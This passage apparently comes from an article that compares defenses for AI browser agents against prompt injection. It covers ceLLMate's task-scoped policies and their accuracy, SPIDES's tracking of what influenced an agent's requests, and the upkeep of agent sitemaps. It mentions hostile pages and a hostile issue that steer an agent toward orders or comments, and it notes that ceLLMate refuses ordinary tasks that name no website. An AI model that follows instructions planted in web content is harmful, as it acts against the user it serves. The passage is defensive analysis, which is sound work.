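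The language model's choice of policies is another weak point, although a hostile page can't influence it. On 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks, three models picked exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time in every category. When a shopping task also needed a value such as a price limit, they got both the policies and the value right in 81% to 97% of cases. Some mistakes gave the agent too much freedom, which the user would have to notice in the confirmation dialog. But she answers one dialog before the task begins, instead of several during it, and no attacker has had a chance to influence the agent by then. ceLLMate also refuses tasks that don't name a website, even ordinary ones such as "buy a coffee maker".

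Agent sitemaps face the same adoption problem as labels. Meng and colleagues doubt that websites will soon offer agents dedicated tools, noting that encrypted connections took about two decades to reach most sites, and the same doubt applies to sitemaps. Their sitemap for GitLab covers 51 actions, and someone has to revise such a list whenever the site changes. Third parties could do some of this work, just as volunteers already maintain the lists that ad blockers use.

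A browser could run ceLLMate and SPIDES together, since ceLLMate restricts which requests a task may make and SPIDES tracks what influenced them. ceLLMate would protect a forgotten account on an unlisted shop, because a task that didn't mention the shop couldn't place an order there. SPIDES would require approval before the agent posted a comment influenced by a hostile issue. Neither would catch a private message that the agent sent to the wrong person on a site the task allowed, if no attacker was involved.
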